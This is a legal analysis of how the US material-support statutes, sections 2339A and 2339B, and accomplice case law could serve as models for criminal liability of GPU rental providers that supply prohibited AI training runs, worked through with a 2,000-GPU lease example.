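# Material-support laws as models for a crime of supplying computing power

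## What do the two material-support laws prohibit, and how would they apply to computing power?

Material-support laws are criminal laws against helping terrorists. The United States has two main ones, both in title 18 of the United States Code. Section 2339A makes it a crime to give support while knowing or intending that someone will use it for certain crimes, such as bombing a federal building. Section 2339B makes it a crime to give support to a foreign organization that the government has designated as terrorist, whatever the support is for. According to *Terrorist Material Support* (Doyle, 2023), a Congressional Research Service overview, the two are among the anti-terrorism laws that federal prosecutors use most.

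Both statutes address a problem that also arises outside terrorism law, which is when to punish the supplier of something ordinary for what the customer does, or might do, with it. Computing power is ordinary too. If a law or an international agreement banned certain AI training runs, its drafters would have to decide whether the companies that rent out the chips should also be liable, and on what terms. A hypothetical offense modeled on section 2339A would be conduct-based, depending on what the supplier knows or intends about the use, while one modeled on section 2339B would be designation-based, depending on who the customer is.

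### How developers rent computing power

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs. A compute provider is a business that rents out GPUs, usually by keeping them in its data center and letting customers send work to them over a network. Providers usually charge by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour.

Rental terms vary widely. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand*, a provider's sales page, offers single GPUs with a one-hour minimum, no contract and a setup time of about 90 seconds. Customers who want certainty can sign for one or two years, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia's B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026). A single customer may also rent a whole facility. SpaceX rented its Colossus 1 data center to the AI developer Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus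 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Google rents from SpaceX too, so even the leading developers depend partly on other companies' hardware.

In a smaller case, a provider rents 2,000 GPUs to a developer that serves a lawful chatbot to the public and also plans prohibited training, meaning a training run that a law or international agreement forbids or that lacks a required authorization. Running around the clock, 2,000 GPUs amount to 48,000 GPU-hours a day, or 1.44 million in a 30-day month. In mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions put Nvidia's H100, an older chip, at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The month's rent would be about $3.9 million at the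 transaction price or $5.1 million at the advertised price. With the newer B200, which EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts at $9.52 in late November, it would be about $13.7 million. That is a significant sum for a small provider, but the sale would be unremarkable. At the H100 transaction price, the rent is less than one three-hundredth of the Colossus 1 lease.

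The developer can use the chips for two broad kinds of work, training and inference. In training, the chips make a model by processing a large body of data and repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a chatbot user's question. A large training run ties many chips together for weeks or months, whereas inference consists of many short, separate jobs. But the same H100 can do either, and a bill for 1.44 million GPU-hours looks the same in both cases.

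One reason to hold the provider liable, even though the developer does the forbidden thing, is that a provider can stop a run partway by cutting off access. Punishing a developer after a run has finished does not undo the run, and someone may already have copied the model. A provider also has a building and assets that a court can reach, while the developer may be a shell company or be in another country. However, the provider knows much less than the developer about what the chips are doing, and a provider that fears prison may turn away lawful customers along with unlawful ones. The October sample of advertised H100 prices covered 34 providers, so a customer refused by one careful firm can try another. That makes voluntary refusals less effective, and it is probably the best argument for a rule that binds every provider.

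General accomplice law would cover some suppliers of computing power if prohibited training were itself a federal crime. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2, anyone who aids a federal crime is punishable as if they had committed it. But as Doyle explains, helpers are liable only if they take part in the venture wanting it to succeed and someone actually commits the crime. The material-support laws can apply before anyone commits the crime being supported, and to helpers who don't want it to succeed.

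### The two laws, element by element

The table lists the elements as they stand in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 2339A* and *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations* (section 2339B).

| Element | Section 2339A | Section 2339B |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Providing material support, or concealing or disguising its nature, location, source or ownership | Providing material support |
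| Recipient | Anyone | A designated foreign terrorist organization |
| Mental element (what the defendant must know or intend) | Knowledge or intent that the support will go toward a listed crime | Knowledge that one is providing support, plus knowledge of the organization's designation, its terrorist activity or its terrorism |
| Link to a crime | Preparing or carrying out a listed crime, or concealing an escape afterward | None |
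| Attempt and conspiracy | Same maximum penalties as the completed offense | Same maximum penalties as the completed offense |
| Maximum prison term | 15 years | 20 years |
| Maximum if anyone dies as a result | Life | Life |

The crimes listed in section 2339A are its predicate crimes, the underlying offenses that the support must be meant to aid. The several dozen predicate crimes include destroying aircraft, taking hostages, and offenses involving biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear material. The section is titled "Providing material support to terrorists," but Doyle points out that a predicate crime need not serve any terrorist purpose. The section's structure therefore doesn't depend on terrorism, and a legislature could apply it to a different list of crimes.

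Section 2339B requires only one of the three kinds of knowledge, so a defendant who has never heard of the official designation can still be guilty if they know that the group engages in terrorism. But the section covers only groups that the government has designated. Knowingly helping a violent organization that is not designated may still violate section 2339A if the helper knows of a planned crime.

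The law against supporting a designated group carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, even though it requires no connection to any crime. The maximum is 15 years under the other law, which requires knowledge or intent about a specific crime. Congress evidently did not treat support for a designated group as the lesser wrong.

Both laws apply to "whoever" does the prohibited act, and Doyle reads that word to include companies. Federal law generally holds a corporation liable for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their work and for its benefit, so a sales manager who knowingly closed an unlawful GPU lease could make the provider liable too. Under section 2339A, an organization faces a fine of up to $500,000 or up to twice the gain or loss from the offense, and the second limit could easily be higher for a multimillion-dollar lease. A conspiracy to provide support is complete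 when the parties agree, so a provider and customer could commit it by agreeing to a lease, before any chips were used.

### From 1994 to 2015

Congress passed section 2339A in 1994 as a small part of a 355-page crime bill. The original definition of material support excluded humanitarian assistance to people not directly involved in the crimes. In 1996, the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act narrowed that exception to medicine and religious materials and created section 2339B.

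The second law was a response to fungibility, meaning that support given for one purpose frees the recipient's own resources for another. In a report that Doyle quotes, the House committee argued that paying for a group's seemingly legitimate activities "frees an equal sum that can then be spent on terrorist activities." If that is right, the purpose of a particular donation doesn't matter, and the law has to ban all support to the group. The Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning in 2010 when it upheld section 2339B in Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project.

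In 2001, after the September 11 attacks, the USA PATRIOT Act raised the maximum prison sentence under both laws from 10 years to 15, or life if someone dies. It also added "expert advice or assistance" to the forms of support and extended section 2339A to attempts and conspiracies. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 added the three kinds of knowledge to section 2339B and expanded section 2339A's list of offenses to include every one defined as a federal crime of terrorism. It also rewrote the definition of support that both laws share. In 2015, the USA FREEDOM Act raised the maximum sentence under section 2339B alone to 20 years.

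The 2004 definition of material support is the change that matters most for computing. It covers "any property, tangible or intangible, or service," and the old list remains only as examples. Before 2004, that list was closed and ended with "other physical assets," so a prosecutor would have had to argue that time on someone else's GPUs counted as "facilities" or "communications equipment," or as a physical asset even though the hardware never left the provider's building.

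### Renting GPUs to a designated terrorist group

Under that definition, a provider that knowingly rents GPUs to a designated terrorist organization already commits a crime under section 2339B, because remote access to chips is a service and falls under neither exception. This holds whether the group trains a model, runs a chatbot or edits video. (The definition uses "training" to mean teaching people a skill.) The law professor Robert Chesney told HuffPost, in an article about internet infrastructure companies, that the definition "really covers anything of value" and works like a full embargo.

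Prosecutors have already used the law against a business that closely resembles GPU leasing. In 2008 Saleh Elahwal pleaded guilty to providing satellite transmission services to Al Manar, the television station of the Lebanese group Hizballah. According to the Department of Justice's *Man Pleads Guilty to Providing Material Support to Hizballah TV Station* (2008), Elahwal received thousands of dollars for the service and admitted knowing that Hizballah operated the station and had engaged in terrorism. His co-defendant Javed Iqbal, who owned a satellite television company, also pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 69 months in prison. Iqbal's lawyer told the court that his client did not support Hizballah ideologically and had carried Al Manar for profit as one of many channels, including adult entertainment, according to JTA's *Man sentenced for broadcasting Hezbollah TV in New York* (2009).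 Like a company leasing GPUs, both men sold technical capacity to a paying customer, and their commercial motive did not prevent their convictions. But because both pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether satellite transmission was a "service."

A jury did consider computer help in the case of Thomas Osadzinski, a computer science student in Chicago. Osadzinski wrote a program that automatically copied and organized propaganda videos of the Islamic State, or ISIS, and taught it to undercover FBI agents he believed were supporters of the group. The jury convicted him of attempting to provide services to ISIS, the trial judge sentenced him to 90 months, and a federal appeals court affirmed in *United States of America v. Thomas Osadzinski* (Scudder, 2024). The opinion confirms that a person can be guilty of an attempt even if the support never reaches the organization. It also explains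 that the jury could convict only if Osadzinski had acted in coordination with ISIS or at its direction, because independent activity, such as praising the group on one's own initiative, is not a "service" to it.

That limit would rarely help a compute provider. A lease is coordinated activity almost by definition, since the customer orders capacity and the provider delivers it. The limit also exists largely to protect speech. The court assumed for the sake of argument that writing and sharing code was expression, but renting out chips is much harder to defend as speech.

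### What neither law reaches

The developer with the chatbot is not a designated terrorist organization, and planning a forbidden training run would not make it one under the present rules. Section 2339B applies to organizations designated under immigration law, which allows the Secretary of State to designate only foreign organizations that engage in terrorism, or have the capacity and intent to, and that threaten the security of the United States or its nationals. An American developer therefore could not be designated, whatever it trained.

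Section 2339A comes closer, because some of its predicate crimes could involve AI. The list includes biological weapons offenses and, since 2004, certain crimes of damaging computers. A provider that rented out the 2,000 GPUs knowing that the customer would use them to prepare such a crime could face prosecution today. The offense would depend on what the customer intended to do with the computing power, since no entry on the list makes training a model a crime in itself. Separate export rules restrict some supply of chips and computing power to foreign customers.

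A compute offense would therefore need its own predicate crime or its own list of designated developers. For a conduct-based version, drafters would have to define prohibited training precisely enough for it to serve as the predicate crime, and decide how early liability begins. Section 2339A covers support used "in preparation for" a crime, and the same words in a compute statute could cover small trial runs and the processing of training data. A designation-based version would not require proof of any particular training run, but some authority would first have to decide which developers to list.

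In the example, the provider commits a conduct-based offense only if it knows or intends that some of the 2,000 GPUs will be used for the prohibited training. It commits a designation-based offense if it knowingly supplies a listed developer, even if all the GPUs are used only to answer chatbot questions.

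## What must be proved when a supplier is charged with aiding a particular crime?

If Congress made prohibited training a federal crime but passed no special law about suppliers, prosecutors could still charge a compute provider with aiding and abetting the crime or conspiring to commit it. Both charges generally require more than knowledge of what the customer plans to do. Courts have worked out what else is required in cases about sellers of ordinary goods and services, such as sugar, guns and internet access. Those cases are a baseline for judging how much less prosecutors would have to prove under a conduct-based offense modeled on section 2339A.

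Someone who aids a crime is guilty of the crime itself, so a provider that aided a prohibited training run would be guilty of prohibited training. Conspiracy is a separate crime that consists of agreeing to commit an offense, usually followed by some act toward carrying it out.

### Sugar and morphine

In the late 1930s, federal prosecutors in upstate New York indicted 68 people over 22 illegal stills near Utica. Those the jury convicted of conspiracy included five suppliers of sugar, yeast or cans, some of which ended up with the distillers. An appeals court reversed those five convictions, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the reversal in *United States v. Falcone* (1940).

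Some evidence suggested that the suppliers knew about the distilling. A wholesale grocer named Alberico sold sugar and cans to one distiller on eight to ten occasions, and a witness overheard him refusing the man credit: "I could not trust you, because your business is too risky." The Court accepted that a jury could find that Alberico knew about the distilling. But the charge was joining a conspiracy among distillers, and someone who doesn't know that a conspiracy exists can't be part of it. The ruling is fairly narrow, because the Court did not decide whether the five suppliers could have been convicted of aiding the distilling itself. Prosecutors had not charged them with that.

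Three years later the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a supplier's conspiracy conviction in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943). Direct Sales was a mail-order drug company in Buffalo, and its customer John Tate was a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. The average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. By late 1939 Tate was buying 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine as the average doctor needed.

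The company had encouraged these purchases. It sold narcotics in bulk at 50% discounts, and it kept offering discounts after the Bureau of Narcotics warned it in 1936 that convicted doctors were using it as a source. After the warning, it stopped sending Tate more than 1,000 tablets at a time. But when he asked for 1,100 in one order, the company sent 1,000 and advised him to order the other 100 separately.

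The Court thought it mattered that morphine was a restricted drug, which doctors could buy only with official order forms. A huge order for morphine can therefore prove that the seller knows the buyer is breaking the law, while a huge order for sugar is at most grounds for suspicion. The restriction also bears on intent, because the lawful market for morphine is small and hard to expand. Discounts and sales pressure therefore mostly create unlawful demand, and a seller who uses them can hardly want anything else. But the Court said in a footnote that a long series of sales, made with knowledge of the buyer's wrongdoing, might still fall short of conspiracy if the seller did nothing to stimulate them.

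GPU-hours are much more like sugar at present. Customers can rent a single GPU within minutes, and a large order could come from many kinds of lawful business. A compute law could change this by restricting the sale itself. If customers needed a permit to rent more than a certain number of GPUs, a provider that filled a large order without seeing one would be closer to the position of Direct Sales, and a prosecutor could argue that the order alone revealed the customer's purpose. That argument would be stronger if the provider had also advised the customer to split the order into two smaller ones.

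### Sellers who know but don't care

A compute provider that learned of a prohibited run would probably not care whether the run succeeded, as long as the customer paid. Whether that provider is an accomplice depends on what "intent" means. The Supreme Court's main modern decision on this question is *Rosemond v. United States* (2014). In a 2025 opinion reproduced by FindLaw (2025), the Court restated the rule that an aider must take some affirmative step to further the offense and must intend to make it easier to commit. The opinion also uses Judge Learned Hand's older formula, that the aider takes part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about."

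*Rosemond* also held that the aider must know about the crime early enough to walk away. That requirement would rarely protect a compute provider that learned about a run midway, since it could still cut off access. But the Court expressly left open the case of a gun-store owner who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how the buyer will use the gun. A provider that leases GPUs at its normal price to a customer who has announced a prohibited run is in much the same position, so a prosecutor would be relying on a point that *Rosemond* did not settle.

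In practice, prosecutors look for signs that the supplier did something special for the criminals. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, compares the prosecutions of FedEx and of the people behind Backpage, a classified-ads website. The Justice Department indicted FedEx in 2014 for shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies, alleging that it had continued despite repeated warnings from federal agencies and Congress, and even after learning that some pharmacy owners had been arrested or convicted. UPS, a competitor, had settled similar allegations for $40 million. The judge in the FedEx case was reportedly skeptical that prosecutors could prove knowledge and intent, and they dropped the case four days into the trial. They gave no reason, so the case is weak evidence about the law, but it does show that general warnings may not be enough to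 win a conviction.

Backpage's staff, by contrast, edited prostitution ads to remove explicit language and coached advertisers on how to get past the site's own moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and juries convicted three others of various crimes. The charges included facilitating prostitution under the Travel Act, which, like aiding and abetting, requires specific intent. According to Just Security, the companies differed in how detailed their help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and how far they had built their businesses around criminals.

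A compute provider might do the equivalent of what Backpage did by configuring a cluster to disguise a prohibited run as chatbot traffic, or by advertising to developers whom other providers had turned away. Ordinary technical support is harder to classify. An engineer who helps a customer link 2,000 GPUs for a training run gives detailed help, but gives the same help to customers whose runs are lawful.

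### Three civil cases about widely available products

Since 2023 the Supreme Court has decided three cases about companies whose customers, or customers' customers, broke the law. All three were civil suits for money, so they do not directly determine when a supplier is guilty of a crime. But the Court applied principles from the law of aiding and abetting in two of them, and a concurring opinion did so in the third.

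*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an ISIS attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. According to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), a victim's family sued under a statute that lets Americans recover damages from anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. The family argued that social media companies had let ISIS recruit and raise money on their platforms. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies, which had treated ISIS supporters like any of their billion-plus other users. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that to be liable, the companies had to have assisted a specific wrongful act, and helping ISIS as an enterprise was not enough. However, the law firm Freshfields points out that the opinion, citing *Direct Sales*, left room for liability where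 a company provides a routine service "in an unusual way."

*Taamneh* would protect a provider that rents single GPUs through a website and knows only that a few of its thousands of customers are probably breaking the rules. It would give less protection to a provider with a negotiated contract for 2,000 GPUs, because the prosecutor could name the customer, the run and the dates.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, claiming that they had aided illegal sales to drug cartels. A federal law shields gun companies from most such suits unless they have violated a law on selling guns themselves. Mexico therefore had to allege that the manufacturers had aided and abetted gun dealers' crimes under 18 U.S.C. § 2. Prosecutors would use the same provision against a compute provider, so this civil case is a fairly good guide to the criminal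 law. The Court again ruled unanimously for the companies. The manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico had not identified the criminal dealers or shown that the manufacturers could identify them.

Like gun manufacturers, chip manufacturers often sell to intermediaries, such as server makers or compute providers, which may in turn supply resellers. A company two steps away from the developer could make the same argument as the gun manufacturers, but a provider that leases directly to the developer could not. That provider could still cite another part of the opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), where the Court doubted that selling to known lawbreakers on the same terms as everyone else could ever count as aiding and abetting without something more. If that is right, a provider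 might escape an aiding charge even if it knew exactly what its customer was planning.

The most recent of the three cases concerned internet access. Over about two years, a company working for music publishers sent Cox Communications 163,148 notices about connections that people had used to copy music illegally. Sony and other music companies said that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for copying during that time, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded them $1 billion. In *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court voted to reverse. The majority held that the provider of a service is liable for a user's copyright infringement only if it intended the service for that use. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or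 that the service has no substantial lawful use.

Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but thought the rule too narrow. Sotomayor pointed out that an internet company would now escape liability even if a new customer announced that their previous provider had cut them off for piracy. In her view, knowledge can sometimes prove intent. If someone hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a particular person with it, a court may treat them as intending the shooting even if they didn't want it. Cox lacked that certainty because the notices identified only an internet connection, which might serve a household or a whole university, and not the person who did the copying.

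A provider that leases 2,000 GPUs to one developer usually knows who its customer is, so under Sotomayor's approach a clear statement from the developer might be enough to prove intent. The majority's rule would protect the provider because GPUs have many lawful uses, but it is a rule of copyright law. The Copyright Act has no general provision on people who help others infringe, and the Court was reluctant to extend the liability that earlier judges had created. Congress can decide the matter itself, and the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) suggests that it could amend the Copyright Act to specify the knowledge or intent required. Section 2339A already specifies the knowledge or intent required for supporting terrorism.

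### What section 2339A changes

Section 2339A requires either knowledge or intent, so a supplier can be guilty without wanting the crime to succeed. If a similarly worded statute had covered illegal distilling in the 1930s, Alberico could have been convicted on the evidence that the Supreme Court found insufficient in *Falcone*. Prosecutors would not have needed to prove that he joined the distillers' conspiracy or did anything to increase their purchases.

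The supplier must still know that the support *will* serve the crime. Knowing that it might is not enough, nor is carelessness. Doyle points to a possible gap in the text, which reads "whoever provides" support where section 2339B reads "whoever knowingly provides" it, but he doubts that courts would convict someone who provided support by accident. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court presumed that a defendant must know the facts that make the conduct illegal, especially where the conduct is traditionally lawful and the penalty severe. Renting out GPUs is also lawful, so courts would probably require some knowledge even if a compute statute did not mention it.

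The drafters would still have to say which facts the provider must know. Suppose a run is prohibited only because the developer lacks an authorization. The provider may know the size of the run and the purpose of the model, yet believe the developer has the authorization. Just Security explains that "knowingly" usually means awareness of the relevant facts, whereas "willfully," which is common in export-control offenses, requires knowing that the conduct is unlawful. Under either standard, a provider that honestly believed the developer was authorized should have a defense. A provider that knew the developer had no authorization, but didn't know one was required, would have a defense only under the "willfully" standard.

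Liability can also begin earlier under an offense modeled on section 2339A than under accomplice law. If the developer lost its funding and canceled the run, the provider would not have aided any prohibited training, though a conspiracy charge might remain if the two had agreed on it. Under a conduct-based offense like section 2339A, the provider could be guilty as soon as it supplied GPUs that it knew were for the run. Earlier liability is probably the most useful feature of this approach for computing, where the aim would be to stop a run before it produces anything.

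The argument against convicting suppliers on knowledge alone is that it makes them responsible for other people's choices. In *Falcone* the appeals court was reluctant to punish a merchant for continuing a "normally lawful activity" just because some buyers misused the goods. That concern is reasonable for a grocer who would have to track every bag of sugar. It is less convincing for a multimillion-dollar lease to one customer who has disclosed a specific plan, since the provider can refuse that customer and keep the rest of its business.

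### Stewart and Prairieland

Few prosecutions under section 2339A involve anything like a commercial supplier, but two of them show how far the law extends. Lynne Stewart was a New York defense lawyer whose client, Omar Abdel Rahman, was serving a life sentence for his part in a plot to bomb New York landmarks. Special prison rules restricted his contact with the outside world. Stewart had promised in writing to follow them, but in 2000 she told a reporter that he had withdrawn his support for a cease-fire by his followers in Egypt.

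Prosecutors first charged Stewart under section 2339B, since the Egyptian group was on the government's list, but the trial judge dismissed those charges because the law was too vague as applied to her conduct. They then charged her under section 2339A, alleging that she had helped to provide Abdel Rahman himself, as "personnel," to a conspiracy to kill people abroad. A jury convicted her, and the federal appeals court in New York upheld the convictions in *United States v. Stewart* (2009). The court held that section 2339A requires knowledge or intent regarding both the support and its purpose, which helped answer the objection that the law was vague.

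The predicate crime in *Stewart* was a conspiracy, so prosecutors had to prove an agreement to kill but not that anyone died. A compute statute could go as far by listing conspiracy to carry out prohibited training as a predicate crime. A provider might then be guilty of supplying GPUs to developers who had agreed on a run but had not written any code. Liability at that stage would rest almost entirely on evidence of what people intended, and that evidence is easy to misread because developers discuss many runs they never attempt.

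A recent case in Texas shows that section 2339A doesn't require a link to a foreign organization or to any group on an official list. On July 4, 2025, a gunman wounded a police officer outside the Prairieland Detention Center, an immigration facility near Fort Worth. Prosecutors called it a planned attack by a cell of antifa, a loose far-left movement. Defense lawyers denied any ties to antifa and said it was a demonstration with fireworks until someone fired a gun, according to OPB's *8 accused of antifa ties convicted on terrorism charges over shooting* (2026). The trial began in February 2026, and more than 45 witnesses testified, according to the Justice Department's *Antifa Cell Members Convicted in Prairieland ICE Detention Center Shooting* (2026).

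On March 13 the jury convicted eight of the nine defendants of providing material support to terrorists, as well as rioting and explosives offenses. *Prairieland shooter convicted of attempted murder, others on lesser charges* (Osibamowo, 2026) reported that the "explosive" was fireworks. The jury convicted only one of the eight, Benjamin Song, of attempted murder. It convicted the ninth defendant only of offenses involving the concealment of documents. According to The Intercept (2026), he had moved boxes of radical pamphlets after his wife's arrest.

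CBS News' *Jury finds defendants guilty of terrorism-related charges* reported that Attorney General Pam Bondi called antifa "a domestic terrorist organization" after the verdict. But prosecutors did not need that label under section 2339A, because its predicate crimes include attacks on federal officers and damage to federal property. A compute offense based on conduct could also apply to an American developer that no authority had listed.

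Seven people were therefore guilty of material support but not of attempted murder, which fits the idea that supporting a crime is a separate offense. The verdict is less informative about businesses. According to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, the jury accepted the prosecution's argument that the defendants belonged to an antifa cell, so the case did not test what a seller must know about a stranger's plans. Experts told the Dallas Observer that the terrorism charges were an overreach and that the verdict could discourage protest. A conduct-based compute offense could have a similar effect on providers if prosecutors used a customer's views or associations to prove what the provider knew.

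### Choosing not to know

A supplier may prefer not to find out about a crime if knowing would make it guilty. The doctrine of willful blindness addresses this by treating someone who deliberately avoids confirming a fact as knowing it. According to Just Security, prosecutors can use the doctrine to establish a defendant's mental state.

The Supreme Court defined willful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case about deep fryers. A Hong Kong company copied all but the cosmetic features of a fryer made by the French firm SEB. It had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings. The company then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any American patents, but didn't tell the lawyer that the design was a copy. Borrowing the doctrine from criminal law, the Court required that the defendant believe there is a high probability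 that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Ignoring a known risk is not enough. The Court held that the company met both requirements and therefore counted as knowing about the patent.

A prosecutor can prove willful blindness in place of knowledge, but willful blindness does not show that the provider wanted the crime to succeed. In an ordinary aiding case, the prosecutor would still have to prove intent. Under a conduct-based offense modeled on section 2339A, the prosecutor would need to prove nothing further about the provider's state of mind, so willful blindness would matter much more.

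### Three versions of the 2,000-GPU lease

Suppose the developer tells the provider's sales manager that three quarters of the 2,000 GPUs will run the chatbot and the rest will be used for prohibited training. If the manager believes this and delivers the GPUs anyway, the provider has committed the conduct-based offense, even if most of the capacity is for lawful work, the provider charges its normal price, or the developer later abandons the run. The "developer" could even be an undercover agent, since section 2339A also punishes attempts. The best defense would be that the manager took the remark for a boast and so did not know that any of the GPUs would be used for prohibited training.

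An ordinary aiding charge on the same facts would be uncertain. The run would have to take place for the charge to succeed. The provider could cite *Smith & Wesson* to argue that it had treated the developer like any other customer. The prosecutor would answer that the provider was dealing with one identified customer who had announced one crime, and would look for evidence of encouragement like that in *Direct Sales*. A special discount for the training portion or advice on keeping the run below a reporting threshold would help the prosecution.

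Suppose the developer says nothing, but the provider suspects the truth and avoids asking. Much depends on how strong the suspicion is and what the provider does about it. If the manager writes to a colleague that this is "almost certainly the banned run" and then tells staff to skip the questionnaire that every other large customer fills in, both parts of the *Global-Tech* test are probably met. If the manager only has a bad feeling, and the company never asks any customer about their plans, the first part probably fails. The second is doubtful because it requires deliberate actions, and it is debatable whether simply not asking is one.

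A conduct-based offense could discourage providers from asking the questions that would reveal a prohibited run, unless the law also required them to ask. A provider with a thorough questionnaire leaves evidence whenever it makes an exception, which it could avoid by asking nothing. How much it could learn without asking depends on what it can observe of its customers' work.

Finally, suppose that the provider sees only a large booking. It has no reason to think that the developer plans anything unlawful, so it isn't guilty of aiding or of the conduct-based offense, even if the prohibited run takes place on its chips. It also isn't willfully blind, because it doesn't believe that a crime is likely. The quantity of morphine was incriminating in *Direct Sales* because everyone in the trade knew roughly how much a country doctor could use. No comparable figure exists for a company that runs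 a chatbot, and 2,000 GPUs is a small order by the standards of leading developers.

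## What must be proved when the recipient is on a government list?

Under a designation-based offense modeled on section 2339B, a compute provider could be guilty without knowing anything about a prohibited run. The prosecutor would have to prove that the provider knew who its customer was, and what the GPUs were doing might never come up at trial.

### What the defendant must know

Under section 2339B, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly supplied the group and knew either that it was designated or that it engaged in terrorism. Doyle, citing Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project, notes that prosecutors don't have to show that the defendant wanted to further the group's crimes. They also don't have to trace the support to any particular use. Congress's reason, given in a 1996 finding printed with the section in the U.S. Code, was that foreign groups that engage in terrorism are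 "so tainted by their criminal conduct" that any contribution helps them carry it out.

A supplier who knew of the group's terrorist activity meets the knowledge requirement even without knowing that the group was on the list. This covers most of the many suppliers who could truthfully say they had never looked at the list, and it is especially useful when the government lists a group late. The United States listed Al Qaeda in 1999, a year after the group attacked US embassies in East Africa, according to The Washington Times (2025). Someone who sold it satellite phones in 2000 might not have known about the listing, but would have had trouble convincing a jury that they hadn't known about the attacks.

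The seller's knowledge is not enough, however, if the group has not been designated. The same sale in late 1998 would not have violated section 2339B, because al Qaeda was not yet on the list. Prosecutors need another law for conduct that took place before a listing. In March 2025, a month after the government listed the gang MS-13, the Justice Department announced terrorism charges against one of the gang's leaders. The charges covered a period before the listing, so prosecutors used a material-support law that requires no designation, according to White & Case's *DOJ Already Filing Material Support Charges After Designating Cartels*.

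Names cause a similar problem. One of the Mexican groups listed in 2025 appears as Cártel del Noreste, which CBS News' *Feds use new terrorism designation to charge alleged Mexican cartel member* identified as "formerly Los Zetas." A supplier who had dealt with the Zetas for years might not recognize the new name, but could still be guilty if they knew what the group did.

A company can change its name more easily than a cartel can, so a compute law would probably need an alternative to proving that the supplier knew of the listing. Like the terrorism law, it could accept proof that the supplier knew what the listed group had done, in this case that the developer had carried out prohibited training. This would catch fewer suppliers than the terrorism version does, because training runs happen inside data centers and are less public than bombings. Whether a run lacked a required authorization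 may also be a legal question that outsiders can't answer. The alternative would therefore mostly catch suppliers who had worked closely with the developer. It would not cover suppliers to a new company with the same owners and staff unless the law treated that company as the listed developer too.

### Selling and buying

Nothing in section 2339B limits it to gifts. Doyle notes that the statute doesn't define "provide," and that courts interpreting the same word in section 2339A have given it its ordinary meaning of "supply." In *United States v. Al Kassar* (2011), which Doyle cites on the knowledge elements, a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of arms dealers who had agreed to sell weapons to the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group on the list. The buyers were actually informants for the US Drug Enforcement Administration. The sellers' profit motive was no defense, as with the satellite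 services sold to Al Manar.

Buying from a listed group can also be a crime, because the group receives the money. The largest corporate case under section 2339B involved both purchases and payments for the group's cooperation.

### Lafarge in Syria

Lafarge, a French cement company now part of the Swiss group Holcim, built a plant at Jalabiyeh in northern Syria for about $680 million. The plant began operating in 2010, a year before the civil war started. Other French companies had left Syria by 2012. Lafarge evacuated its foreign staff that year but kept the plant running with Syrian employees, who later described snipers, kidnappings, and threats of dismissal if they stayed home, according to *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026), an article on the website Justice Info.

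The company's Syrian subsidiary paid the armed groups around the plant to keep it open. The Justice Department's *Lafarge Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Provide Material Support* describes three kinds of payment to ISIS and the al-Nusrah Front, both on the US list. The subsidiary made monthly "donations" so that workers and trucks could pass checkpoints. It bought raw materials from suppliers that ISIS controlled. Eventually it agreed to pay ISIS 750 Syrian pounds for every ton of cement it sold, and expected ISIS in return to block or tax its competitors' cheaper Turkish cement. In July 2014 a senior executive told colleagues that Lafarge was ready to share the "cake," meaning the profit.

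The managers tried to hide all this by using personal email accounts, having intermediaries submit invoices that falsely described their services, and asking ISIS to leave Lafarge's name off the paperwork. They also backdated the termination of one intermediary's contract to August 18, 2014, shortly after the UN Security Council called on countries to prohibit business with ISIS and al-Nusrah.

From August 2013 to October 2014, the two groups received about $5.92 million, and the intermediaries another $1.11 million. When the subsidiary abandoned the plant in September 2014, ISIS seized cement worth about $3.21 million at the prices ISIS charged. The subsidiary's sales over the period were $70.3 million.

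In October 2022 Lafarge and the subsidiary pleaded guilty in federal court in Brooklyn to conspiring to provide material support. The judge sentenced them the same day to probation, $90.78 million in fines and $687 million in forfeiture. The total, $777.78 million, was about 11 times the subsidiary's sales during the scheme and more than 130 times the payments to the two groups. The Justice Department said this was the first time it had charged a corporation with material support for terrorism.

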